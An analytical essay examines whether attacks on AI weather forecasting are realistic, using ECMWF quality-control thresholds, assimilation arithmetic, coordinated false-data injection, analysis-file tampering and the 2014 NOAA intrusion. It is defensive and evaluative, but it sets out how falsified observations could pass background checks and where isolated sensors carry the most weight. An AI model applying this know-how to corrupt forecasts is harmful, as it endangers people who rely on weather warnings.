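Five degrees is probably far too high, since it treats all 200,000 readings as independent and ignores smoothing. Still, counting dimensions isn't enough to dismiss the satellite attacker, and it is less reassuring if a few places matter much more to the forecast than the rest. Smoothing is a better reason to doubt that the attack would work. In *Huber norm quality control in the IFS*, ECMWF scientists Tavolato and Isaksen (2010) note that satellite data mainly improve the broad temperature and humidity analysis, while small, fast-developing weather systems depend mainly on conventional observations, such as those from stations, balloons and aircraft. Imgrund and colleagues place no limit on how sharply their perturbation varies between grid points, so one satellite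 may reproduce it poorly.

### What the automatic checks do to a deliberate change

Quality control would not flag a grid perturbation at its original size. But an attacker who wants to make up for the losses in assimilation needs larger changes, which the checks could catch.

ECMWF lists the standard limits for the background check in its 2026 documentation. The squared departure may be up to 25 times its expected value for wind, temperature and humidity (five standard deviations), and up to 36 times for surface pressure (six standard deviations). The expected value combines the background and observation errors. If both are 1 °C, the standard deviation of the departure is 1.4 °C, and the check rejects a thermometer reading more than about 7 °C from the background.

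ECMWF is stricter with high-level winds estimated by tracking features such as clouds in satellite images. It multiplies the limit for these by 0.1, which leaves about 1.6 standard deviations if the factor applies to the squared departure. Sea-surface winds measured by satellite radar get no background check, only a ceiling of 35 metres per second on both the measured and the background wind. Satellite radiances, on which the single-satellite scenario mostly relies, go through further tests that depend on the channel and instrument, but the documentation doesn't list the thresholds.

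ECMWF may not currently apply the limit of five standard deviations to weather stations. Tavolato and Isaksen report that in September 2009 the centre relaxed the limit to typically 15 standard deviations for most conventional observations, which would allow the thermometer in the example to be 21 °C off. The values in the 2026 documentation are defaults that staff can change in a settings file, so the table may not show the relaxed limits.

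Either way, the check accepts observations that differ widely from the first guess, and it allows larger differences in unsettled weather. ECMWF re-estimates the background error in every cycle from an ensemble of parallel assimilations, and the estimate is larger where the first guess is less certain. If the estimate rises from 1 °C to 3 °C near a developing storm, the limit of five standard deviations widens from 7 °C to almost 16 °C, and the gain for a lone thermometer rises from 0.5 to 0.9.

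The centre could relax the limit because it had improved variational quality control, a later step that gives outlying observations less weight. In ordinary assimilation, a reading's pull on the analysis grows in proportion to the distance between them. Under the Huber norm, which ECMWF introduced along with the wider limits, the pull stops growing beyond a certain distance. The earlier method cut an outlier's weight almost to zero. Holm (2014) adds in *Variational Quality Control*, an ECMWF training lecture, that this stage checks all types of data together but does not replace the background check.

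The table shows the effect of the Huber norm in a simple case with illustrative figures. Each false sensor reads 7 °C above the background, just inside the five-standard-deviation limit, and each genuine sensor agrees with the background. All errors have a standard deviation of 1 °C, and a sensor's pull stops growing at 1.5 °C.

| Sensors in the same area | Shift in the analysis without the Huber norm | Shift with the Huber norm |
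|---|---|---|
| 1 false | 3.5 °C | 1.5 °C |
| 1 false, 5 honest | 1.0 °C | 0.25 °C |
| 5 false, 5 honest | 3.2 °C | 1.25 °C |
| 5 false | 5.8 °C | 5.8 °C |

A single falsified observation works poorly as an attack, especially when there are accurate observations nearby. Five falsified observations that agree with each other and have no accurate ones nearby keep their full weight, because the analysis moves so close to them that they are no longer outliers.

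The Huber norm reduced the influence of wildly wrong readings, but it also increased the influence of small falsifications. Because outliers no longer inflated the statistics, ECMWF could reduce the observation errors it assumed for these data to about 80% of their previous size, on average. For the lone thermometer, this raises the gain from 0.5 to 0.61.

When thinning dense data, ECMWF keeps one surface report per box of about 17 kilometres, and one aircraft report per box of 44 kilometres at low levels, widening to 95 kilometres higher up. For some satellite radiances, the final spacing between reports from the same satellite is roughly 120 or 250 kilometres. Only 10 to 20% of radiance reports pass screening, compared with around 40% of conventional ones. For many microwave instruments, the software first averages neighbouring readings into "superobservations", so opposite changes to those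 readings cancel before assimilation begins.

All this makes a finely patterned attack from one satellite much harder. In some cases, the choice of which report to keep also depends on the readings themselves, so a falsified value may change the selection and invalidate the attacker's calculation. But thinning also discards genuine readings near the false ones, which removes some of the redundancy that would have diluted a falsification.

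Bias correction deals with persistent errors. Most instruments read slightly high or low, so ECMWF estimates these offsets, mostly during assimilation, and subtracts them from the departures. If an attacker adds the same amount to every reading from a satellite, the correction will gradually remove it. A change that averages to zero, as Imgrund and colleagues require, largely escapes this correction but is still subject to the smoothing. An attacker who can alter only one satellite's readings is therefore limited to patterns that are too broad for the smoothing to remove and too varied for the correction to treat as an instrument error.

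Because the correction learns from the data, an attacker could also corrupt it. If a false offset lasts long enough for the system to learn it and then stops, the system will keep subtracting it from accurate readings for a while. Data with reliable calibration, such as balloon measurements, limit such errors.

Other safeguards act on whole data sources. ECMWF's monthly blocklist removes stations that have recently been unusually noisy or biased relative to the background. ECMWF also has automatic warnings for sudden changes in a source, which have covered satellite data since 2008 and conventional data since 2013, according to *Automatic checking of observations at ECMWF* (2014). Both safeguards would be more effective against a long campaign than against a falsification lasting one cycle.

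ECMWF also checks whether the final corrections to temperature and wind are abnormally large. If they are, the system only recomputes the analysis fields by a slower route and does not reject the observations responsible.

### Checks designed for accidents

Imgrund and colleagues are very likely right that checks designed for ordinary faults would miss a subtle change computed by an attacker. But even if the change passes every check, the gain matrix K reshapes it, so the pattern that reaches the grid may not be the one the attacker computed.

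A better reply is that the system treats agreement between observations as a sign that they are right, which it has to do because real storms also produce readings far from the background. Tavolato and Isaksen give the example of Storm Martin, which reached the French coast on 27 December 1999. ECMWF's forecasts had the storm too weak and in the wrong place. When ECMWF later reconstructed the weather of that period with the old quality control, the background check rejected most of the pressure readings near the storm's centre, including the lowest, 963.5 hectopascals. A manual analysis showed that all the French readings were correct. In an experiment with the Huber norm and relaxed limits, every station kept at least 16% of its weight, the storm's centre moved west to where the observations put it, and its pressure fell substantially.

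The rules that let these stations correct the analysis would also let a group of false readings distort it, if they described a storm consistently. ECMWF could tighten the limits again, but it would then miss some real storms. Tight limits also would not protect against every attack. If the background has missed a storm, as it partly did with Martin, an attacker who wants to keep it hidden only needs false readings that agree with the background. The check will then reject stations that correctly report the storm.

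A few of ECMWF's rules do penalise agreement between observations. The software rejects four consecutive layers of a balloon profile if all four are at least mildly suspicious, which for temperature and wind means more than three standard deviations from the background. It also removes reports from the same place with identical contents. Neither rule applies to separate stations whose reports are consistent with each other.

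In the version that went live in May 2026, ECMWF repeats the screening during assimilation and compares the readings with the latest estimate instead of only with the original background. This should help against an isolated false reading, since genuine readings nearby pull the estimate away from it. But if a group of false readings has already pulled the estimate towards its values, the next round of screening will accept those readings more easily.

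Imgrund and colleagues also suggest that an attacker could spread smaller changes over several cycles, since each analysis feeds into the next background. In the redundancy example, suppose that the weather stays the same and one of n sensors is wrong by d in every cycle. The background gradually absorbs part of the error, and the shift in the analysis grows from d/(1 + n) in the first cycle towards d/n. With ten sensors measuring the same air, nine of them accurate, the shift rises only from 9% to 10% of d, so assimilation still gives good protection. It gives very little if the attacker controls the only sensor. The analysis then moves halfway to the false value in the first cycle, three quarters of the way in the second, and eventually all the way, while the departure that the background check measures shrinks each time.

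## The case that a few well-placed observations are enough

Assimilation protects the analysis best where accurate measurements outnumber false ones. Over much of the ocean, measurements are sparse, so one sensor may supply most of the system's information about the surrounding air. If a storm is forming there, a small error in the analysis can grow into a large error in the forecast a few days later. On this view, a few false readings would be enough for an attack, without changing millions of grid values, if they came from a place where the forecast is sensitive and accurate measurements are scarce.

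### How much a forecast depends on one reading

Weather centres already calculate this dependence, because they want to know which observations improve their forecasts. Langland and Baker, of the US Naval Research Laboratory, describe the method in *Estimation of Observation Value Using the NAVDAS Adjoint System*. They start from a single number J that summarises the forecast. Their J measures the error of a 72-hour global forecast, but J could equally be the forecast wind over London.

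The calculation runs backwards in two steps. The first uses the adjoint of the forecast model, a program that carries derivatives from the end of the forecast to its start. It gives the sensitivity gradient g. The second step carries g back through assimilation:

∂J/∂y = Kᵀg = (HBHᵀ + R)⁻¹HBg

Here y is the list of observations, and the right-hand side comes from transposing the formula for K. It is easiest to read from right to left. B smooths g, removing most of its fine detail. H picks out the result at each instrument. The inverse then divides the influence among the instruments that measure the same air.

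Suppose n sensors are in one place, each with the same error variance as the background. Let G be the effect on J of raising the analysis there by one degree, along with the related changes around it, which taper off smoothly. Each sensor then has a sensitivity of G/(n + 1), so a lone sensor gets G/2 and one of 99 sensors gets G/100. If the lone sensor is in a developing storm where G is 50 times larger, adding a false degree to its reading changes J 2,500 times as much as adding one to the reading of one of the 99. One isolated observation can therefore outweigh thousands elsewhere, even though its gain is only 0.5.

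All of this assumes that the effects are linear. The formula uses a linear approximation of the forecast model and holds K fixed, although screening and the Huber norm make the real gain depend on the readings. Langland and Baker tested the approximation on 30 days of forecasts from the northern summer of 2002, comparing its estimate of how much each day's observations changed the 72-hour forecast error with the actual change. The estimate had the right sign every day and was within about 19% of the actual value on average. Their adjoint left out moist processes such as condensation. *Forecast-error-sensitivity to observations in the UM* (Marriott and Lorenc, 2011) reports that a linear approximation at the UK Met Office accounted for about 95% of the effect on 24-hour forecasts with these processes and roughly 80% without them.

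Those tests used ordinary observations and physics-based models. The effects of large, deliberate falsifications could depart further from the straight line. A learned model may also be sensitive in different places from a physics-based one. In *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026) found in a three-variable chaotic system that a network's sensitivities can be least realistic where it forecasts best.

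### When a small area holds most of the sensitivity

The earlier calculation about dimension assumed that every grid value matters equally. Concentrated sensitivity changes the result a great deal.

Suppose that the attacker can change N values by a typical (root-mean-square) amount ε. The most effective choice is to change each value in proportion to its entry in g, which moves J by ε√N‖g‖, where ‖g‖² is the sum of all the squared sensitivities. Now suppose that the attacker can reach only a share p of the values, and that these hold a share q of the squared sensitivity. To restore the full effect, the changes must grow by a factor of

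1/√(pq).

If all values have the same sensitivity, q equals p, and the factor for 0.1% of the values is 1,000. If that 0.1% accounts for half of the squared sensitivity, the factor falls to 1/√(0.001 × 0.5), or about 45.

Imgrund and colleagues' limit of 0.25% of the background error then becomes about 11%. For a typical background error of 1 °C, that is a change of 0.11 °C in the analysis. A single thermometer with a gain of 0.5 could cause this change by reading 0.22 °C too high, which is far below the background check's limit of about 7 °C.

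The margin is much smaller if the 0.25% refers to variance, as the paper's detection rates suggest. The change in the analysis is then 2.2 °C, and the lone thermometer has to be wrong by about 4.5 °C. Its reading could still pass the background check, but the Huber norm, with the cut-off used in the earlier table, would limit the change in the analysis to 1.5 °C.

On the one-degree grid, 0.1% of the values could be all the variables in about 65 neighbouring columns of air, which near the equator would cover a square roughly 900 kilometres across, about the size of a weather system. The assumption therefore isn't absurd, but the figure of one half is only an illustration. In *Calibrating Attribution Proxies for Reward Allocation in Participatory Weather Sensing*, Ballandies, Chiu and Tessone (2026) altered the input to two learned models at 468 points across Europe, one point at a time, and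 measured the effect on six-hour forecasts for individual cities. The five most influential points accounted for 47.5% of the total effect on average, which is some evidence of concentration. However, a forecast for several days ahead will usually depend on a wider area than a six-hour forecast.

The calculation also assumes that the attacker can change each selected value independently. A single sensor can only raise or lower the values around it together, in one smooth pattern. It recovers more of the calculated effect if the sensitivity around it is broad enough to match that pattern.

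### Where extra observations have made a difference

Researchers have studied that question for decades to improve forecasts. In a targeted-observation campaign, they calculate where a forecast is most sensitive and send an aircraft to take measurements there. The aircraft usually releases dropsondes, instruments that measure a profile of the air as they fall.

In February 1999, the US Navy's model failed to predict a strong trough of low pressure along the American West Coast. It was the model's largest 72-hour error for the western United States and Canada in three years. In *Observation Sensitivity and the Mix of Observing Systems*, Baker and Langland used the case to compare one real flight with three hypothetical deployments. For each, they calculated how much the dropsondes should reduce the expected variance in their measure of forecast error. The last column of the table divides this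 reduction by the number of dropsondes.

| Deployment | Dropsondes | Expected reduction in variance, (J/kg)² | Reduction per dropsonde |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual flight | 11 | 40,010 | 3,600 |
| Flight through strong but fine-grained sensitivity | 20 | 11,231 | 560 |
| Flight through broad sensitivity in the mid-Pacific | 20 | 90,916 | 4,500 |
| Drifting balloons that release dropsondes across the ocean | 45 | 129,539 | 2,900 |

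The flight through fine-grained sensitivity did worst because the pattern of sensitivity was finer than the distance over which background errors are correlated. The researchers had expected it to do best, and it sampled the kind of area that earlier campaigns had often targeted. With the same number of dropsondes, the flight through broad sensitivity did eight times better measured by variance, or nearly three times better measured by the square root of variance.

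An attacker who looked only at the sensitivity gradient would therefore have picked a poor place for false readings. But the calculation also supports the case that a few well-placed observations are enough. The most influential routine observations came from three relatively isolated weather-balloon stations in sensitive regions. Their influence fell when the hypothetical dropsondes were nearby.

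An observation's influence also depends on how much error the system assumes the instrument has. *Forecast Impact of Targeted Observations* (2011) reports an experiment with dropsondes released in the lee of Greenland and a regional version of the Met Office's model. The maximum forecast improvement was 5% with the usual assumed errors and between 7% and 10% when those errors were halved. In the lone-thermometer example, the same halving raises the gain from 0.5 to 0.8. An attacker who could falsify two instruments equally well would therefore have more influence through the one with the smaller assumed error.

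### What impact statistics measure

Routine data show the same contrast between isolated and crowded observations. Over the 30 days of Langland and Baker's study, 4,082 synthetic pressure values reduced the 72-hour error by a total of 25.5 joules per kilogram, while 797,830 satellite wind measurements reduced it by 29.3. On average, each pressure value therefore had about 170 times the effect of each wind value. The pressure values were estimates supplied from Australia, which the assimilation system treated as observations. They mattered most in the Southern Hemisphere, where it was winter and the conventional network was thin.

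Those figures come from a system that used about 250,000 observations in each analysis studied. ECMWF now uses many times more, which should reduce the influence of any one observation, but the contrast remains. In *The importance of additional surface-based observations in data-sparse regions*, ECMWF scientist Ingleby (2021) compared stations on remote Pacific islands with stations on well-observed continents. The isolated stations reduced the error of 24-hour forecasts far more than any single station in the dense networks.

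A forecast can be sensitive to errors far from where it fails. Ingleby cites earlier work that traced poor six-day forecasts over Europe to errors that began in Canada or the tropical east Pacific.

Data-denial experiments measure influence more directly, by withholding a group of observations and rerunning the forecasts. Ingleby describes one in which ECMWF scientists removed all surface-based observations, including those from balloons and aircraft, from 464 forecasts between June 2016 and March 2018. The 24-hour wind forecasts generally lost the most accuracy near the missing stations or just downwind of them, especially in areas with some of the densest networks. Dense networks have more influence in total, but it is spread over many stations, so an attacker would have to control a large share of them.

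Airlines grounded flights during the Covid pandemic, and the resulting drop in aircraft reports was an unplanned version of this experiment. Ingleby found no obvious loss of skill in the forecast records for 2020, although other results suggested that forecasts for the upper atmosphere would have been better with the usual reports.

Removing an observation is a weaker intervention than falsifying it. In Langland and Baker's method, the impact of an observation is its departure from the background multiplied by its sensitivity. For a genuine reading, the departure comes from the weather and ordinary errors. An attacker can choose the size and sign of the departure, within the limits the checks allow. In the running example, a typical genuine departure is 1.4 °C and the limit is about 7 °C, so a false reading could have up to five times the typical effect before the Huber norm reduces it. Impact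 statistics show where the influential observations are, but they don't set an upper limit on the harm a false one could do.

### Most observations hardly matter on a given day

The same statistics are less favourable to an attacker who controls an arbitrary station. Langland and Baker found that a sizeable fraction of observations had only a small effect on the 72-hour error. The largest effects, whether they reduced or increased the error, occurred in small clusters within storm tracks, along branches of the subtropical jet stream and near tropical cyclones. These areas move with the weather. Someone who controls one fixed station would have to wait for a sensitive area to reach it, and could then influence the forecast only for places downstream whose weather depends on that area.

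Many good observations make the forecast worse. At the Met Office, Marriott and Lorenc found that only about 51% of observations reduced the forecast error. They gave three reasons: observations contain random errors, the analysis treated as the truth when checking the forecast has its own errors, and the atmosphere amplifies some errors while damping others. Because of the third, even a perfectly accurate reading can degrade the forecast. It improves the analysis overall, but assimilation may divide the correction wrongly between a pattern that will grow and one that will fade, making the growing error slightly larger.

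They estimated the size of each effect with a toy model. The table gives the share of observations that improved the forecast.

| What the toy model included | Share that helped |
|---|---|
| No errors in the observations or the checking analysis, and no error growth | 100% |
| Errors in the checking analysis only | 67% |
| Observation errors only | 64% |
| Growth of some errors and decay of others only | 66% |
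| All three | 58% |
| All three, with an inaccurate background-error matrix as well | 54% |

An attacker who falsified a reading without knowing the forecast's sensitivities would therefore have little better than an even chance of making the forecast worse, and the effect would usually be small. But forecasters couldn't identify a false reading just because it made a forecast worse, since almost half of genuine readings do too.

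A few observations are more likely to be enough when their sites are chosen carefully. *Sparse Sensor Placement for Reducing Forecast Errors in Ensemble Kalman Filtering* (2026) describes algorithms that choose five extra observing sites one at a time, each time picking the site with the largest expected benefit. The first site had the largest impact with all three algorithms compared. However, whoever chooses the sites needs a good estimate of the sensitivity on that particular day.

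### False readings that agree with one another

So far, each false reading has been small enough to pass the checks on its own. Research on electricity networks suggests that an attacker who controls several sensors could make larger changes by keeping their readings consistent with each other.

The operator of an electricity grid estimates the state of the network from many meters. If x is the state, z the list of readings and H the matrix that converts a state into the readings it would produce, the operator finds the estimate x̂ that fits best and looks at the residual, z − Hx̂. A large residual suggests a faulty meter. In 2009, the computer scientists Liu, Ning and Reiter pointed out that an attacker can pick any change c in the state and add Hc to the readings. The best estimate then moves to x̂ + c, and the new residual is

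(z + Hc) − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂,

which is the same as before. This is false data injection. For example, suppose that 10 units of power flow into a junction and 6 and 4 flow out. Meters that falsely report 12, 7 and 5 still balance, so a test that looks for imbalance finds nothing wrong.

The same principle applies to weather. False pressures, winds and temperatures that together describe a plausible storm would support one another, as the genuine readings from Storm Martin did.

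Weather assimilation also uses a background, which the basic grid problem lacks. The background acts like an extra set of readings, one for each value of the analysis, that the attacker can't change within the current cycle. If the attacker adds Hc to the observations, their departures from the background change by Hc, and the analysis moves by KHc instead of the full c. The attack therefore shows up in the departures, though a moderate one would still pass the background check.

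Independent instruments are a stronger obstacle, because an attacker who controls only some of them can't alter the others' readings. To escape notice completely, the false change c must not affect what the uncompromised instruments would measure, which means that Hc is zero for each of them. Few patterns useful to the attacker meet this condition where balloons, aircraft and several satellites measure the same air, but many do where one source supplies almost all the information.

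The background isn't a full defence, at least in simple systems. A Kalman filter estimates a changing state with the same update equation as weather assimilation, using its own last prediction as the background. Zhang, Zhou and Tokekar (2018), in *Strategies to Inject Spoofed Measurement Data to Mislead Kalman Filter*, computed false measurements that pulled such a filter's estimate away from the true state. In their simulations, a chi-square test on the residuals did not detect the attack. The filter has far fewer variables than the atmosphere, and a weather centre has more checks than one residual test, so the result shows only that false data can go undetected even when a system has a background.

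### One instrument as many coordinated observations

An attacker who controls a satellite instrument can change many measurements of the same weather system together. If the satellite is in a polar orbit, the attacker also doesn't have to wait for a sensitive storm to reach a particular station.

Research on Kalman filters indicates that an attack does more damage when the false signals are coordinated across sensors. In *A Study Of Optimal False Information Injection Attack On Dynamic State Estimation*, Lu and Niu (2017) fixed the total strength of the false signals sent to a target-tracking system. Choosing the right correlations between the signals, and the right division of strength among the sensors, significantly increased the filter's error. *A State Estimation and Malicious Attack Game in Multi-Sensor Dynamic Systems* (2015) states that when several sensors all measure position, the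 attacker's best strategy is to make the false signals perfectly correlated.

If 1,000 readings bear equally on the same part of the analysis and their errors are independent, most of the errors cancel, and their sum grows only with the square root of the number of readings. If the errors all push the forecast the way the attacker wants, their sum grows in proportion to the number of readings, which makes the effect of 1,000 readings about 32 times larger. To achieve this, some readings may have to rise while others fall.

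Dense coverage could also let an attacker exploit the fine-grained sensitivity that caused the dropsonde flight to fail. According to Baker and Langland, the forecast becomes more sensitive to observations of such small features when there are more of those observations. ECMWF's thinning and averaging remove much of this advantage, so the instrument is most useful for targeting broad patterns of sensitivity.

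The total influence of one instrument is harder to estimate. By Ingleby's figures, satellites provided about 74% of the total observation impact at ECMWF in 2019. Divided equally among roughly 90 instruments, that is 0.8% each, close to the 1% that Imgrund and colleagues assumed for one satellite. The real shares are far from equal, and an instrument that supplies microwave radiances, the most influential type of satellite data, probably has more than an average share. It also has the most counterparts, because several satellites carry similar instruments, and their accurate readings would conflict with any false ones.

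These shares describe the average effect on forecast error, but an attacker would care about one forecast for one place. An instrument with less than 1% of the global impact could have a much larger share over a cloudy ocean storm that few other instruments had measured in the past few hours. Langland and Baker found that the average impact of an observation rose steeply where more than 70% of the sky was cloudy. They suggest that such regions may be more sensitive, or that each observation there may carry more weight because there are fewer.

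### The experiment nobody seems to have published

A direct test would compute the most damaging set of false weather observations and pass it through an assimilation system. No published study appears to have done this, even with a simplified system. The three attacks on learned models change gridded values, the research on false data injection concerns other systems, and the impact statistics describe genuine observations. Two recent studies come closer to the direct test.

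Ballandies and colleagues tested whether owners of private weather stations could cheat a scheme that pays them according to their influence on a forecast. They simulated one, three or five stations whose owners exaggerated the local departure from the usual climate, mostly by 10% to 50%, at points chosen largely at random. The effect on the forecasts was negligible on average, but with FourCastNet, a few of the five-station cases increased the forecast error by as much as 38%. The simulated readings changed the input grid directly, and the researchers note that whether one real station would noticeably change the analysis is a separate question. They did not coordinate the false readings or optimize them for harm, so the rare large errors arose without any attempt to find them.

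In *Domain-Adaptive Data Assimilation for Global AI Weather Forecasting*, Seo, Brenowitz and colleagues (2026) passed artificial observations through a form of assimilation that adjusts an earlier state of the atmosphere until a learned model's short forecast from it fits the observations. They shifted temperatures at scattered points over the Tibetan Plateau, about five to six kilometres above sea level, by up to 5 °C in either direction. The analysis moved in the direction of the shift and roughly in proportion to it, including at points between the altered ones. Outside the region, the typical change stayed below about 0.08 °C.

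The near-proportional response supports the linear assumption, at least for this method and a single starting time. The forecasts give less support to the idea that a local falsification will grow. Over the next ten days, the average temperature difference over the plateau shrank, although the warm and cold versions developed into distinct forecasts. But Seo and colleagues applied the same shift at every point and did not choose the place or the day for its sensitivity. An attacker would choose both, and no one has measured how much that would help.

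## The case that a tampered analysis feed is enough

An attack on the analysis feed avoids screening and the gain. Someone who alters the analysis file after assimilation and before the learned model reads it can change every value, as the published attacks assume. The attacker doesn't have to find observations that would produce the computed grid. *FABLE* (2025), another attack that alters a model's input directly so that its forecasts for chosen places match the attacker's values, needs the same kind of access.

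This attacker also has better information than one who falsifies observations, because they can read the analysis before altering it rather than having to predict it. The time available is short, but Deng and colleagues needed only about nine minutes to compute a perturbation.

Two practical limits remain. GenCast needs two successive states, so an attacker who replaces only the newest file controls half of its input. Files also store rounded values. If a file uses 16 bits per value for temperatures that span 100 °C, it can only represent steps of about 0.0015 °C. A change of 0.05 °C would survive this easily, but rounding would blur one of 0.0025 °C. (These are the two possible sizes of Imgrund and colleagues' noise budget in the earlier example.)

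### How an analysis reaches other users

Many learned models have public weights, and Imgrund and colleagues note that the latest models produce a forecast in under ten minutes on a single computer. National weather services, companies and research groups can therefore run these models themselves if they can get a starting state.

Weather centres publish starting states along with their forecasts. ECMWF's free data include a file for hour zero of the forecast, which gives part of the starting state on a quarter-degree grid. ECMWF runs its forecasts four times a day, keeps the latest 12 runs online and copies the data to three commercial cloud platforms.

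Other organisations then build on those copies. *ECMWF AIFS Single forecast*, for example, is a third-party archive of AIFS output made from files on one of the cloud platforms, so some users are several steps away from the original file. They may also rely more on the free data as its quality improves. Open-Meteo, a company that redistributes the forecasts, says in *ECMWF transitions to open data* that the free versions used to have a coarser grid and an extra two-hour delay, and that users can now get the full 9-kilometre resolution.

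The safeguards that ECMWF describes on its download portal mainly keep the data available. ECMWF limits the portal to 500 simultaneous connections and directs users to the cloud copies if they have trouble. For each file, the portal lists a name, a scheduled date, a size and an identifier. The size would reveal an incomplete download, but not a file in which someone had changed some of the numbers. The identifier would reveal such a change only if ECMWF computed it from the file's contents. According to ECMWF Code4Earth's *File naming convention*, part of the centre's open-data training material, each data file also has an index file that describes the fields inside it. That description doesn't show that the fields' values are genuine.

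The usual protection is a checksum, a short code computed from the whole file, which changes if any value changes. It works only if the attacker can't replace the checksum as well. An attacker can't forge a digital signature without the publisher's secret key. But when an intermediary converts the data to another format, the original checksum and signature no longer match, so the intermediary has to verify the file before converting it and then sign the new version.

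### Why not change the forecast instead?

An attacker who can rewrite the analysis can often rewrite the forecast too. Imgrund and colleagues consider corrupted observations a more realistic threat than access to a forecasting system's output. That doesn't make tampering with the analysis more realistic than tampering with the forecast, because both may be stored on the same system.

One reason to alter the analysis is that the model then produces a complete, believable sequence of weather. When Imgrund and colleagues removed Cyclone Amphan's rain over land, the forecast showed the storm weakening at sea. Someone who edited the forecast by hand would have to make wind, pressure and rain agree at every step. But an attacker who can replace the output can avoid that work by running the public model on their own computer from an altered analysis and substituting the resulting forecast for the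 genuine one. Nobody else sees that analysis, so the perturbation can be as large as the attacker likes.

Access is a better reason for an attacker to tamper with the analysis instead of the forecast. A national weather service may protect its own computers well but still depend on an analysis produced elsewhere. An attacker who compromises that source can alter the service's input without access to its forecasts.

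An altered file could also affect many users at once, including some who run different models. But each of the published perturbations exploits the sensitivities of the one model it was computed for. If a perturbation has little effect on other models, their forecasts will contradict the false one. A large, physically consistent change would probably affect most models, but it would also be easier to notice.

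Finally, an altered analysis makes the attack harder to identify afterwards. If an attacker has replaced only the forecast, an engineer who reruns the model from the stored analysis will get a different result. If the attacker has altered the analysis, the rerun will produce the false forecast again, and the engineer may conclude that the model was wrong.

### Comparing copies, forecasts and analyses

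The engineer could still discover the change by comparing the stored file with another copy. Imgrund and colleagues' statistical test has to allow for natural errors, but two genuine copies of the same file are identical, so even one changed digit shows that something is wrong. Keeping the perturbation small, the main achievement of the pixel-space attacks, therefore doesn't hide it from a checksum or a direct comparison of copies.

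The documentation page *ECMWF (IFS and AIFS)* for Herbie, a download program, lists ECMWF's server and commercial cloud platforms as alternative sources, so a user could already fetch two copies of a file and compare them. One of the cloud copies goes back to January 2022, so a user could still check a file long after ECMWF had deleted it from its own server. The comparison would not reveal tampering if the attacker altered the original before anyone copied it.

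Users can also compare their forecast with ECMWF's own. ECMWF runs AIFS from its internal analysis, so tampering with a downloaded file would not change that forecast. A user who runs the same model should get a similar result. Different models normally disagree somewhat, but a hurricane that appears in only one of the forecasts should prompt questions.

Comparing the file with another centre's analysis is less sensitive. If temperatures in the two analyses have independent errors of 1 °C, they will typically differ by 1.4 °C, which would hide a change of 0.05 °C. But the comparison could expose changes of many degrees, such as those that Arif and colleagues' temperature-only attack probably required.

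Running the same learned model from both analyses would be more informative. The perturbation is in only one of them, so the false storm should appear in only one forecast. The extra run takes minutes. Genuine analyses sometimes lead to different forecasts too, so a disagreement would be a reason to investigate but not proof of tampering.

### One user's copy or the producing centre

If an attacker alters one user's copy, the producing centre's analysis remains correct. The next genuine file arrives about six hours later, and the false storm will disappear from the user's forecast unless the attacker alters that file too. Imgrund and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker would have to keep up the manipulation until someone acts on the forecast. With four runs a day, seven more would start before an event two days ahead. Each would require another alteration and give the user another chance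 to notice. One false run might be enough for a trader who only wants to move energy prices briefly, as in the scenario Deng and colleagues describe.

If an attacker at the producing centre alters the version of the analysis prepared for distribution, all users receive the same false values, so comparing their copies would not reveal the change. A checksum computed after the alteration would match the false file. The centre's next assimilation cycle would be unaffected if it used a separate internal version.

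If the attacker alters the internal version, the short forecast from it carries the change into the next background. Let δ be the change and M the linear approximation of that short forecast. With genuine observations and a fixed gain, the change that remains in the next analysis is

(I − KH)Mδ,

where I is the identity matrix, which leaves its input unchanged. The background changes by Mδ, and the observations remove KHMδ of it.

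The table shows this formula's results for the earlier toy examples, assuming that the weather and the gain stay the same and that the short forecast neither amplifies nor weakens the change.

| Genuine thermometers and altered pattern | Left after one cycle | Left after three cycles |
|---|---|---|
| One thermometer | 50% | 13% |
| Nine thermometers in one place | 10% | 0.1% |
| Two neighbouring points, altered in the same direction | 34% | 4% |
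| Two neighbouring points, altered in opposite directions | 91% | 75% |

Dense observations quickly remove a broad change to the analysis but are much less effective against a fine pattern. The smoothing that makes fine patterns hard to create with false observations also makes them hard to remove with genuine ones. ECMWF's corrections can't remove an altered pattern finer than about 80 kilometres.

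The forecast model may remove the perturbation, since short waves often fade as the model mixes neighbouring air. At ECMWF, the background comes from the physics-based model. There is no particular reason to expect a perturbation designed for a learned model to grow there, although part of it could grow if it fell in a developing storm. The published attacks on GenCast, FourCastNet and GraphCast don't include a later assimilation cycle, so they don't show how long such a change would last.

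### The 2014 intrusion at NOAA and later incidents

Attackers have gained access to systems that distribute weather data. The U.S. Department of Commerce Office of Inspector General's *Successful Cyber Attack Highlights Longstanding Deficiencies in NOAA's IT Security Program* (2016) is an audit of the 2014 intrusion that Arif and colleagues cite. In early September 2014, an attacker exploited flaws in public web applications and compromised three systems at the NOAA office that manages satellite data. The most important of these sends satellite data to the National Weather Service, US military forecasters and forecast centres abroad. The attacker gained complete control of some components, but these were in an administrative network, not in the distribution system. The attacker then used stolen passwords to enter three more NOAA systems.

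The attacker took usernames, passwords, system configuration details and NOAA's records of its investigation. On 20 October, an unrelated attack defaced a public website on one of the compromised systems. NOAA responded by disconnecting the satellite office's systems from the internet, which stopped the distribution of satellite data until 22 October. The office never recovered the data gathered during the interruption. US forecast officials could not fully determine the effect on their weather models.

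The only alterations the audit describes are malware on NOAA's computers and the defaced website. It reports no falsified satellite data, analyses or forecasts. According to PBS's *Chinese hackers breach U.S. weather system*, a NOAA spokesman said the forecasts delivered at the time were accurate. But the record is incomplete. NOAA could not establish everything that had been taken, because some logs were unavailable and the attacker had encrypted the stolen data.

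Even if the attacker had falsified the satellite data, the attack would have been in observation space, because the distribution system supplied measurements, not analyses. The intrusion shows that an outsider can get into a weather agency's data systems, but it isn't a precedent for an analysis-feed attack.

Reports of later incidents don't describe falsified analyses either. Nextgov's *Audit Finds 'Hostile Probes,' Breaches of Weather Satellite System* (2016) covers ten security incidents connected with a US weather satellite programme. NOAA declined to give details, citing national security, so the public record doesn't show what the intruders did.

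Other cases concern access to websites, which can be unavailable while the analysis behind the forecasts remains correct. In June 2026, pro-Iranian hackers said they had attacked the US National Weather Service's website (Threat Beat, *With heat dome bearing down on U.S., pro-Iran hackers claim attack*, 2026). Latvia's weather centre restricted access to its warning system and other online services because of a possible cyber threat (Jauns.lv, *Drošības apsvērumu dēļ ierobežota LVĢMC brīdinājumu sistēmas un citu tiešsaistes pakalpojumu darbība*).

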